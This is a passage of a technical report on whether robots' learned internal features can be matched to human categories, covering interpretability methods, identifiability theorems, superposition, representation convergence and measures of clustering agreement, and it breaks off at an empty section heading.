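# Matching a Robot's Learned Features to the Categories People Use

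## Learned features, human categories and the people who supervise robots

A robot that learns from data develops internal quantities that no engineer specified. Some correspond to things people have words for, such as a door, a cup or a grasp. Others correspond to a mixture of things, or to something with no everyday word. These quantities shape what the robot does next, so anyone who supervises it, investigates its failures or takes over its controls has reason to know which words fit them.

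A *feature* is a quantity computed from the robot's sensor data and selected by learning rather than by a designer. A *category* is a grouping that people already use and can apply to new cases, such as "door" or "the gripper holds the bowl". A feature's *name* is the category somebody assigns to it, and it can be wrong. A system's *representation* is the full set of features it uses to describe its situation. People have representations too. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe both person and robot as receiving observations through their own senses and reducing them to what seems relevant to the task. For a robot holding a mug of coffee, that might be the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and the distance from the user's belongings, but the person's list may differ from the robot's.

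### An arm, a bowl and a plate

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains its method for diagnosing failures using the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting scene to success or a time limit. A *policy* is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Here, it receives camera images and produces movements throughout the episode. A policy that also takes a written instruction is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts that term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes a language model that only picks a skill from a ready-made list.

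*VLA-Adapter* (2025) gives the input and output sizes for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that researchers often use to test these models. The policy receives an instruction and two colour images, each 224 by 224 pixels, one from a camera that watches the scene and one from a camera on the wrist. It outputs seven numbers that drive a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm. The policy therefore turns roughly 300,000 pixel values and a sentence into seven numbers, and whatever it represents about the bowl is in the steps between.

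Researchers look for a category such as "the gripper holds the bowl" in the *activation*, the vector of numbers that one layer of the network produces at one moment. Ahmed and colleagues point out that almost every number in an activation is non-zero at almost every step, and that no single number corresponds to a category like this. Each number mixes parts of many quantities, so researchers search for directions in the activation. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A direction found this way is called a feature, and it has no name at first.

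People help train robot policies and supervise them in use. Many of the demonstrations from which VLAs learn come from *teleoperation*, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, which Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe as expensive and hard to scale. Teleoperated arms are much older than learned policies. Raymond Goertz and Argonne National Laboratory developed the first mechanical one in 1948 for handling radioactive material behind shielded windows. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which a person gives only general orders and the remote machine works out the smaller steps. A person supervising a VLA has much the same role, and the term *operator* includes both people who steer robots and people who supervise them. In some newer systems, the joystick controls a latent action, a learned quantity that the robot expands into a full movement,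 so the operator needs to know what pushing the stick to the left will do.

### Twenty-nine numbers without labels

A much smaller robot provides a clearer example of a machine discovering features. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) simulated a mobile robot in a six-by-four-metre room and put a learning program, the agent, in charge of it. At each step the agent receives 29 numbers between 0 and 1 and can send two numbers back. It has no information about what any of these numbers mean.

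The first 24 of the robot's 29 incoming numbers are distances to the nearest object in 24 directions, capped at one metre. One of the distance sensors is broken and always returns 0.2. The 25th number is the battery voltage, and the last four form a digital compass, with a 1 for whichever of east, north, west and south the robot most nearly faces. The two outgoing numbers set the speeds of the right and left treads.

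The agent starts by moving at random. It picks a motor command, holds it for one second (ten time steps), picks another, and goes on like this for five minutes, which yields 3,000 observations. From these it computes two measures of how differently any two sensors $i$ and $j$ behave. One is the average gap between their values:

$$d_{1,ij}(t)=\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}|x_i(\tau)-x_j(\tau)|$$

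The other compares how often each sensor takes each value, whenever that happens. The agent divides the range of values into 50 bins, records the share of time that each sensor spends in each bin, and takes half the summed differences:

$$d_{2,ij}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\left|(\mathrm{dist}\,x_i)_l-(\mathrm{dist}\,x_j)_l\right|$$

On each measure, a sensor's threshold is twice the distance to its nearest neighbour. Two sensors count as similar if each falls within the other's threshold on both measures. The agent then groups sensors that are connected by a chain of similar pairs, so two sensors on opposite sides of the robot can end up in the same group even though their readings are only weakly related.

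The agent put 23 sensors in one group and left six on their own. The group contains all the working distance sensors and nothing else. Pierce and Kuipers added the labels "defective", "battery voltage", "east", "north", "west" and "south" beside the six single sensors in the printed list. The agent's output contains only groups of index numbers. Its sorting differs from the obvious human one in one place, since a person who knew the hardware would put the four compass readings together.

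The agent then gives each of the 23 sensors in the group a position, so that the distances between positions match the first of the two measures. The positions form a ring in two dimensions, with a gap where the broken sensor belongs. The agent next averages how the pattern on the ring shifts under different motor commands, and from this it finds two basic motions. Human readers again supply the names, which are turning on the spot and advancing.

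Finally, the agent generates new quantities by applying a few mathematical operations to those it already has. One of these is labeled *s-g-im-lmin-tr-val*, after the steps that produce it: take the raw senses, form the group, arrange it as an image, find a local minimum, track it over time, and read off its value. Pierce and Kuipers explain this quantity as the distance to a nearby wall or object, but the agent kept it because it passed a test of controllability. Turning leaves it unchanged. Advancing lowers it when the robot faces the wall, raises it when the robot faces away, and has no effect when the robot moves parallel to the wall. It was the only candidate that responded to the motor commands and did so predictably in every context, and the agent later used it to follow walls.

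(Pierce and Kuipers themselves apply the word "feature" more widely, to any function of the current and past sensor values, raw readings included. The 23-sensor group and the wall distance are features in the narrower sense too, because learning picked them out.)

The agent's discoveries depend on where it has been. The sensor model it learned in a cluttered room still worked in a T-shaped one. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, however, opposite sensors often gave similar readings, so the agent arranged its sensors in four dimensions instead of a ring and counted three basic motions, although the robot has two. In a circular room three metres across, it found no controllable quantity. A robot moving alongside a curved wall soon changes its distance from the wall, so the effect of advancing looked unpredictable. A person would have kept talking about the distance to the wall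 in both rooms without noticing a difficulty.

In *Toward Bootstrap Learning for Place Recognition*, Kuipers and Beeson moved from these noise-free simulations to Lassie, a physical robot with a laser range-finder that returns 180 distances per scan. Lassie drove 50 circuits of a rectangular room and stopped before and after the turn at each corner, giving eight distinct situations and 400 scans. An unsupervised clustering method sorted the scans into four groups. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle look alike to a laser, so they shared a group. The experimenters had cut a small notch out of one corner to distinguish it, but the clustering treated the notch as noise. Lassie could separate all eight situations only after it built a map from the order in which it encountered them.

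### What a match between feature and category can mean

Saying that a feature "is" the distance to the wall or the grasp of the bowl conflates three questions, and evidence on one of them can leave the others unanswered.

*Is the feature on when the category applies?* A researcher can check this from recordings alone, by marking the frames in which the gripper holds the bowl and seeing whether the feature is active in those frames and inactive in the rest. Each of Lassie's groups appeared reliably at a given corner but also at the opposite one, so "north-east corner" would have been a poor name for it. Conversely, a feature may be active only during grasps but miss most of them, for instance because it responds to the bowl in only one scene.

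A feature can reliably accompany a grasp without causing the movement. The wall-following robot's control law takes the wall distance as an input, so anyone can read the formula and see that the distance affects the movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such formula. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that seeing a feature rise and fall in step with events on a video does not establish that it has a causal role. The usual test is to intervene on the feature. Ahmed and colleagues use clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value while the robot runs, to see whether the arm moves as the feature's name predicts, such as downward for "the arm goes down next".

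Intervening on a robot takes more work than intervening on a chatbot, because a robot reaches a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps in a row, whereas a language model outputs a word that people can read immediately. Jin and colleagues add that a change in a single movement may be just noise.

A successful intervention on a feature may not show that the feature has been named correctly. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. An object and its location vary together during training, so a feature that appears to represent the basket could equally represent the place where the basket used to be. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Likewise,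 clamping a feature can show that it matters to grasping the bowl without showing that "bowl" is the right word for it.

*Can a person use the name to predict or direct the robot?* Ahmed and colleagues consider a gripper that closes short of the bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too early. If the feature named "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, their monitor reports an early decision to close. An operator could act on that report, and would probably look for a different repair than if the monitor had reported an error in the bowl's position. But the name has to mean the same thing to the operator as it did to whoever chose it, and it has to appear while there is still time to step in. A feature can be accurate and causally important without meeting either requirement. Only a trial with operators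 can establish whether the name helps them.

### Two neighbouring problems

Naming a robot's learned features sounds similar to the older symbol grounding problem but is a more modest task. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes the problem of how symbols inside a system can have meaning for the system itself, rather than only meaning borrowed from the people who interpret them. Harnad's example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Feature names are meant for human interpreters, so a name may serve an operator well whether or not it or the feature means anything to the robot.

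In imitation research, the "correspondence problem" is how to map one body's movements onto another's. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the example of dolphins that imitate human trainers by lifting their tails when the trainers lift their legs. The problem in this report is instead how to match a quantity inside the robot to a word that people use.

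### The order of work

It helps to start by measuring how closely a particular robot's groupings match the ones people make. If the gap is wide, developers can narrow it by teaching the robot human categories during training, or by leaving the training unchanged and naming the features afterwards. Either way, the names need to be tested on held-out episodes, which were not used to learn the feature or choose its name, and by clamping the feature. A name that passes both tests can be shown to an operator on a control or monitor. Some features will still have no name, and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to leave them unnamed.

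## Why a robot's features differ from the categories people use

A robot needs landmarks to work out where it is, and engineers have usually chosen them. *Bayesian Landmark Learning for Mobile Robot Localization* (Thrun, 1998) compares landmarks that a robot learned with two that people had chosen, doors and ceiling lights. The learned landmarks worked better, and at least one of them was hard for a person to see.

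### Landmarks in an 89-metre corridor

The robot had wheels, a colour camera and sonar sensors, which measure distance by sound. It drove along 89 metres of corridor in Thrun's building, past doors, an elevator, trash bins and two windows, and took 9,815 snapshots over 12 runs. The camera faced the outer wall in some runs and the inner wall or the ceiling in others. Thrun reduced each image to 140 numbers for brightness, colour and texture, and added 24 sonar readings. Each snapshot came with the robot's position but no label such as "door".

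The robot keeps a probability for every position $\xi$ in the corridor, written $\mathrm{Bel}(\xi)$. Driving shifts this distribution and also blurs it, because the wheels slip. Sensing sharpens it again. A small neural network turns the 164 numbers into a feature $f$ that is either 1 or 0, and the robot multiplies the probability of each position by the chance of getting that value there. If $f$ tended to be 1 beside doors, a reading of 1 would raise the probability of every position next to a door and lower the rest.

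Thrun trained the network to make the expected position error after one such reading as small as possible. Written with sums in place of integrals, that error is

$$E=\sum_{\xi^*}P(\xi^*)\sum_{f}P(f\mid\xi^*)\sum_{\xi}e(\xi^*,\xi)\,\frac{P(f\mid\xi)\,\mathrm{Bel}(\xi)}{P(f)}$$

Here $\xi^*$ is the robot's true position, and $e(\xi^*,\xi)$ is the driving distance from there to another position $\xi$. The fraction is the updated probability of $\xi$. Training changes the network's weights to lower the error $E$. The formula includes no target for $f$ itself, so a network learns to respond to doors only if doing so lowers the error.

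The table gives the average share of the error that one snapshot removes when the robot already knows its position to ±2 m.

| Camera direction | Landmark chosen by people | One learned network | Four learned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer wall | Doors: 8.3% | 14.9% | 41.7% |
| Inner wall | Doors: 1.4% | 14.2% | 36.7% |
| Ceiling | Ceiling lights: 15.6% | 21.0% | 42.9% |

The column for one network gives the fairer comparison, because each method that people designed looks for a single kind of landmark. Four networks do much better because they learn to respond to different things. The test favours learning in one respect, because Thrun trained the networks for this corridor, direction of travel and degree of uncertainty, while a door detector should be of some use in any building with doors.

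The learned features' advantage grew over longer drives. In 35 trials, the robot started with no information about its position. After 30 metres of driving, the door method still had an average error of 7.46 metres. With four learned features, the error fell to that level after 4 metres.

Thrun then looked at what the networks responded to, and found a mixture of doors, hallways, blackboards, dark spots and wall colour. In several runs the networks had become sensitive to one place that looked to him like any other. It turned out that an irregular pattern of ceiling lights left the wall there slightly darker. People barely see this, because their eyes compensate for the overall level of light, but the camera is very sensitive to it. (Thrun's software had already evened out the average brightness of each image, so the networks may have responded to contrast within the picture.)

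When Thrun trained a network for a robot that could be anywhere in the corridor, the network responded only to wall colour. About a quarter of the corridor was orange and the rest was light brown.

These descriptions are based on plots of each network's output along the corridor, which Thrun compared with what was at each point. As with the soup and the basket, the plots don't show whether a network responds to an object or to its location.

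### Sensors, usefulness and circumstances

A robot's features, such as the dark patch of wall, differ from people's categories because its sensors differ from human senses. People's categories follow distinctions that human senses make easy, while a camera or a sonar ring makes other distinctions easy. Thrun warns that introspection can mislead designers, because a feature that helps a person navigate may not suit a robot.

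Sensors can't explain the wall colour, though, because anyone can see that a wall is orange. The cause is the training objective, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the corridor. Two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart, so the expected error is 29.7 metres. Now suppose the orange quarter is at one end and the feature detects colour perfectly. A quarter of the time, the robot is in the orange part, which is 22.25 metres long, and the expected error drops to 7.4 metres. The rest of the time, it is in the brown part and the expected error is 22.25 metres. The average is 18.5 metres, which is 37.5% less than without the feature.

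Even a perfect door detector would barely help a robot locate itself in a corridor with evenly spaced doors, because a robot that has just detected a door could still be at either end. In Thrun's measurements, with an uncertainty of ±50 m and the camera facing the outer wall, detecting doors removed 5.02% of the error, while using the learned feature removed 36.9%.

People have the word "door" because they open doors, knock on them and tell visitors which one to take. None of this matters to a robot trained only to work out where it is. Designers can add a second training task, such as predicting how the scene will change, in the hope of getting more suitable features. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, object that this only shifts the work to devising the task, which takes expertise.

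Which feature is most useful also depends on how precisely the robot's position is already known. If it is known to within two metres, wall colour is nearly useless, because the wall is usually the same colour everywhere the robot might be. Doors and dark spots vary over shorter distances, so they are more useful. A person's idea of a door stays the same whether or not the person is lost. When Thrun tested the networks trained for ±2 m uncertainty at other levels of uncertainty, they did less well, although they still matched or beat the doors and ceiling lights. An engineer who names the features a robot learned for one situation therefore can't assume that training for another will produce the same features.

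### Why a good fit to the data does not settle the features

Many robots learn features without a task like Thrun's, by compressing their sensor data so that they can reconstruct it. The resulting features are not necessarily more natural. There is a mathematical reason why a good compression need not contain one number for size and another for weight, even if objects differ in both.

Take a robot that handles boxes, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be a box's size and weight, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a box is then

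$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

A box with size 1.0 and weight 1.0 has $u_1=1.41$ and $u_2=0$. Its distance from the origin is the same as before, and across all boxes $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent and standard normal.

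A model that describes boxes by $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore generate exactly the same sensor data as a model that uses size and weight, provided it rotates $u_1$ and $u_2$ back before computing what the camera will record. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of rotation to illustrate a lack of *identifiability*, which means that different internal quantities fit the observations equally well, so we can't tell from the observations which are the true ones.

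The two descriptions are quite different to a person. The first rotated feature is something like overall bulk, and the second is heaviness for a given size. If a box becomes one unit larger but its weight stays the same, both features change, to 2.12 and −0.71. An operator who had named $u_1$ "size" would see it rise even when only the weight increased. Any other angle of rotation would fit the data just as well.

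The normal distribution is unusually symmetric, so this could look like a special case. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. ("Disentangled" means that each feature changes with only one underlying factor.) Let the data depend on $d>1$ factors with a density that is a product, $p(\mathbf z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, which makes the factors independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them completely, in the sense that

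$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The proof reduces every case to the rotation above. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and converts the percentiles to standard normal values. It then applies a rotation or reflection that mixes every coordinate with every other, and finally undoes the first two steps. The new factors have the original distribution, but each depends on all the old ones.

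A learner might happen to find size and weight exactly, but it can't distinguish them from features that mix the two using sensor data alone. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

The task may still be possible in practice, because the theorem concerns arbitrary data. Real scenes have structure, which a learning method with suitable built-in preferences, or *inductive biases*, could exploit. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

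Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see whether existing methods have such preferences. They ran six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds, on seven collections of simple images whose true factors they knew. A random seed fixes the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the features matched the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

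The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They tried choosing settings using one image collection and one score, then applying them to a different collection with a different score. The resulting model equalled or beat a randomly selected one in 54.9% of trials, which is hardly better than chance.

These were small image models, not robots, but the mathematics applies to camera data from any source. Two robots that learn from the same recordings could end up with different features just because their random seeds differ, and a list of names made for one robot's features could be wrong for the other's. Bobu and Peng similarly conclude that robotics methods designed to avoid human supervision produce factors that need not correspond to concepts in a person's representation.

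### What additional information can recover

Later work has looked for information that would rule out the mixed versions. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the classical linear case, in which independent factors can be recovered if they are not normally distributed and each reading is a weighted sum of them. A camera image of a box is far from a weighted sum of the box's properties, and when the relation is nonlinear, having independent factors that are not normally distributed is no longer enough to recover them.

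In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) use a second observed variable, such as the time of each reading. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of reading and time from pairs with shuffled times. The classifier can succeed only by learning how the factors underlying the readings vary with time, and under certain conditions that is enough to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the approach to models that can also generate data. They assume that the factors are independent of one another once the extra variable is known.

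The box example shows why this helps. Suppose the robot also records which of two suppliers sent each box. The first supplier's boxes vary as much in size as in weight. The second's vary twice as much in size, so on a plot they form an ellipse stretched along the size axis. The ellipse is slanted relative to the rotated axes, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are correlated among the second supplier's boxes and fail the condition. Size and weight satisfy it for both suppliers. If the second supplier's boxes were larger on average but had the same spread, the rotated features would also satisfy the condition. Khemakhem and colleagues need to exclude roughly that situation to get their strongest result.

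Even that result leaves the order of the factors and the scale of each one undetermined. Size might come out as the second feature instead of the first, on a stretched scale, and someone would still have to recognise it as size. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also points out that the guarantees from this line of work hold as the amount of data goes to infinity, so they can't be used to work out how much data a real project would need.

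*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists other kinds of information researchers have used, including interventions, changes over time, several views of the same scene, and restrictions on which factors can influence which. Robots are well placed to collect some of this information because they record continuously, many have more than one camera, and they can push an object and see what changes. Pierce and Kuipers's simulated robot similarly used its own movements to select the wall distance.

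However, these theorems are about the factors that generated the data, and people may not have words for those factors. If the boxes came from a machine with one dial for bulk and another for density, a method that worked perfectly would find bulk and density. An operator who thinks in terms of size and weight would still have to translate between those features and their own categories.

### More features than coordinates

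A rotation leaves as many features as coordinates, so rotating back gives each factor its own coordinate. This may be impossible in a neural network. A common explanation for why single neurons, the coordinates of an activation, mix several quantities is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When most features were active most of the time, the network stored the two that counted most towards the training error at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored additional features in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because reading one feature picks up a little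 of its neighbours. But if features are rarely active together, interference is rare, and the network can filter out small amounts of it.

In the simplest example, a network stores two features in one coordinate, feature $a$ as a positive number and feature $b$ as a negative one, so the coordinate holds $a-b$. A decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers $a$ correctly whenever $b$ is absent, and the same decoder with the sign reversed recovers $b$ whenever $a$ is absent. If both features equal 1, the coordinate is 0 and both decoders fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, a decoder of this kind recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

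Robot policies seem to be good candidates for superposition because a household robot may need to represent hundreds of objects and events, very few of which are present at any moment. If they do use superposition, the features mixed in a single coordinate may all have ordinary names. To separate these features, researchers give a sparse autoencoder more directions than there are coordinates.

However, the demonstration used artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far it applies to real networks. Shi and colleagues note that neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence of superposition on their own, because a plain rotation produces them without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes superposition to architectures that place few constraints on how training arranges features, so a different design might avoid it.

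A sparse autoencoder's high score on standard evaluations is also poor evidence that the network uses the directions the autoencoder finds. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### Whether better models converge on the same representation

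One objection is that the mismatch may shrink as models improve, because robots and people live in the same world and any sufficiently good learner may end up representing it in the same way. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis as the claim that images, text and sounds are all partial views of one underlying reality, and that larger and better models come closer to a common representation of it, whatever data they learn from. If brains share that representation, human categories should become easier to find in machines as the models improve.

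Huh and colleagues found that similarity between vision and language models rises with the models' ability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of this rise is an artefact. Some similarity measures give wide networks positive scores even for unrelated data. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair looks better by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image belonged to which caption, recomputing the scores, and counting only similarity above what shuffled data could produce.

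Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One standard measure compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A second measure depends only on whether two models agree about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

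*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more agreement than that. For each model, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree, using the shortest possible links, and then counted the links that two models had in common. This large-scale structure also became more similar as models grew more capable. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

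The strongest evidence against convergence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input. Training also made them less alike, lowering their average similarity score from 0.864 to 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that this family of measures gives inflated scores, so the exact values may be unreliable. The study compares its result to biology, where mammals have similar early visual areas but very different systems for planning and movement. If the comparison holds for robots, a policy's features for edges and surfaces might look familiar to people, while those close to the motor commands might not.

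On balance, the evidence favours a limited convergence, in which capable models increasingly agree about which things are alike. This would help with naming, because a category such as "cup" is easier to find if cups lie close together. It doesn't remove the problem of rotation, though. Two boxes with sizes 1 and 2 and the same weight are one unit apart both before and after the 45-degree rotation. Two models could therefore agree on every distance and still have no individual feature in common. None of these studies looked at robot policies.

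*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that compare people's judgments of how similar pictures are with a model's activations. Models that recognise objects better often match the human judgments worse, and most of the vision models in one large comparison matched them poorly before any adjustment. A linear transformation of the activations, learned from people's judgments, could reduce the gap. The models therefore probably already represented much of what people respond to, though along different axes and in different proportions, and human data was needed to find it.

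## Measuring how far a robot's groupings agree with people's

A robot that sorts objects without labels produces numbered groups, while people who sort the same objects produce groups with names such as "cup" and "box". Nobody knows in advance which number goes with which name. The usual measures avoid this problem by using pairs of objects, because any two objects are either in the same group or in different groups, whatever the groups are called.

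### Counting pairs

Suppose people sort eight objects into four cups and four boxes. A robot taps the same objects and sorts them by sound into two groups, one with three cups and one box, the other with one cup and three boxes. Eight objects make 28 pairs, which divide as follows.

| | Robot puts the pair together | Robot separates the pair |
|---|---|---|
| People put the pair together | 6 | 6 |
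| People separate the pair | 6 | 10 |

The *Rand index* is the share of pairs on which the two sortings agree. Here it is 16 out of 28, or 57%.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this, so that identical sortings score 1 and random ones score 0 on average. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, write both indices in terms of four counts. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $P$ the number that people put together, $Q$ the number that the robot puts together, and $T$ the number that both put together. Then

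$$R=\frac{N+2T-P-Q}{N},\qquad AR=\frac{R-E(R)}{1-E(R)}=\frac{2(NT-PQ)}{N(P+Q)-2PQ}$$

$E(R)$ is the average Rand index when objects are assigned to groups at random and the group sizes stay the same. The expected value of $T$ is then $PQ/N$, which is $12\times12/28=5.14$ in the example. The actual value is 6, so the robot did only slightly better than chance. The expected Rand index is 0.510, and the adjusted index is $(0.571-0.510)/(1-0.510)=0.125$.

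The score is low even though the robot put six of the eight objects in the right group, because random grouping would do at least this well almost half the time. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects for the first group, and 34 of them give a split at least as good as the robot's. The other 36 put two cups and two boxes in each group and score −0.17.

The raw Rand index becomes more misleading when there are many groups, because most pairs of objects are then in different groups in both sortings. In one of Warrens and van der Hoef's examples, people sort 56 objects into two groups of 20 and two groups of eight. A second sorting matches the small groups but completely mixes the large ones. The Rand index is still 0.74, while the adjusted index is 0.36.

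A different weakness of the adjusted index is that large groups dominate it. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, and a group of eight only 28. If the second sorting gets the large groups right and mixes the small ones completely, the adjusted index is 0.90. If the small groups were medicines and cleaning products, a household robot could get that score without being able to tell them apart. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting an adjusted score for every group. In this example, each small group would score only 0.20.

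The pair counts can also show whether the robot has split a human category or merged two of them. $T/P$ is the share of people's pairs that the robot keeps together, and $T/Q$ is the share of the robot's pairs that people keep together. A robot that separates metal cups from plastic ones has a low $T/P$, but an operator can label both groups "cup". If the robot has merged cups with boxes, $T/Q$ is low and no choice of labels will separate them. Precision and recall are similar measures for a single named feature.

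### Containers and upside-down containers

Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues (2011), in *A Behavior–Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories*, gave a humanoid robot ten containers, including baskets, buckets and a flower pot. The same ten objects turned upside down served as non-containers. In each trial the robot dropped a small block over the object, then grasped, moved, shook, flipped and dropped the object. It ran 100 trials with each of the 20 objects, recording sound and movement.

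For each combination of an action and a sense, software clustered the recordings into types of outcome, such as the block moving along with the object. It counted how often each type occurred with each object and grouped objects with similar counts. The robot was given the identity of each object it handled, but not which objects were containers.

This produced twelve sortings of very different quality. Sorting by the sound of flipping separated containers from non-containers perfectly, because when the robot flipped a container, the block inside fell out and hit the table. Grasping and moving were so quiet that sorting by their sounds put all 20 objects in one group. Seven of the twelve sortings matched the human labels better than chance. The robot then searched, again without human labels, for the single sorting that shared the most information with all twelve. That sorting put 19 of the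 20 objects in the right group.

Griffith and colleagues measured agreement by *information gain*, which is how much the uncertainty about an object's human label falls when one learns its group:

$$IG=H(O)-\sum_i\frac{|O_i|}{|O|}H(O_i)$$

$H(O)$ is the entropy of the labels over all the objects, and $H(O_i)$ is their entropy within the robot's group $O_i$. When half of the objects are containers, $H(O)$ is 1 bit, and a perfect sorting scores 1.

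Information gain and the adjusted Rand index can rank the same sortings differently. Sorting by the sound of the dropped block produced three groups: seven containers with one non-container, the nine other non-containers, and three soft containers that muffled the sound. The combined sorting has two groups, and each sorting puts one object in the wrong group. Information gain is 0.78 for the three groups and 0.76 for the combined sorting, while the adjusted Rand index is 0.60 and 0.80. Information gain doesn't penalise splitting, so a robot that gave every object its own group would score a perfect 1. A comparison with shuffled labels, which Griffith and colleagues included, would reveal this problem because the shuffled version would also score 1.

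The choice of objects helped the robot. Each object appeared both ways up, so size and material could not distinguish the two categories, and the loose block made containment easy to hear and see. The result also depends on which human categories the researchers compared with the robot's sorting. If they had labelled the objects "soft" and "hard", the combined sorting would have scored about zero, although those are also valid categories.

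The robot learned what its two groups looked like in depth images and then correctly classified 29 of 30 unfamiliar objects, missing only a mixing bowl. But the order of the data mattered, and only 62 of 100 random orderings reproduced the original combined sorting. A follow-up, *Object Categorization in the Sink* (Griffith, Sukhoy and colleagues, 2012), showed that a robot could also separate containers from non-containers by the sound and feel of running water. More recently, in *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot* (Henry and Kennington, 2024), a robot used an approximate model of curiosity to build categories before it had any words for them.

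### Fifty objects and nine people

Everyday categories are less clear-cut than "container". In 2007, Nakamura, Nagai and Iwahashi had a robot look at, squeeze and shake 40 toys of eight kinds. According to Griffith and colleagues, its categories came close to people's when it used all three senses. It could also predict the hardness of a new toy from its appearance, but not its sound.

A later study from the same research group, *Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot*, began by measuring how much people agree with one another. Araki, Nakamura and colleagues asked nine people to sort 50 household objects, including plush toys, snacks and spray cans, into 8 to 14 groups by their own criteria. For each pair of people, the researchers calculated the share of objects that both had put in the same category. This share was highest with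 11 groups. With fewer than 10, people had to merge some categories, and they chose different ones.

The researchers used the most common sorting into 11 groups as the standard and set the robot's software to form 11 groups too. The robot photographed each object from 36 angles, grasped it five times with a hand containing 162 touch sensors, and shook it near a microphone. Volunteers also described some of the objects in words, so the learning was not purely unsupervised.

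When only five objects had descriptions, the robot put 69% of objects in the right group if it learned from them one at a time, and 76% if it processed them all together. With descriptions for all 39 training objects, those figures rose to 92% and 100%. When descriptions were scarce, the robot tended to put plastic drink bottles with shampoo, which sounds similar when shaken, and yarn with plush toys, which feel similar. These groups are reasonable for a robot that shakes and squeezes things, but a group that mixes drinks with shampoo doesn't suit a person who wants a drink.

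### Whose sorting is the standard

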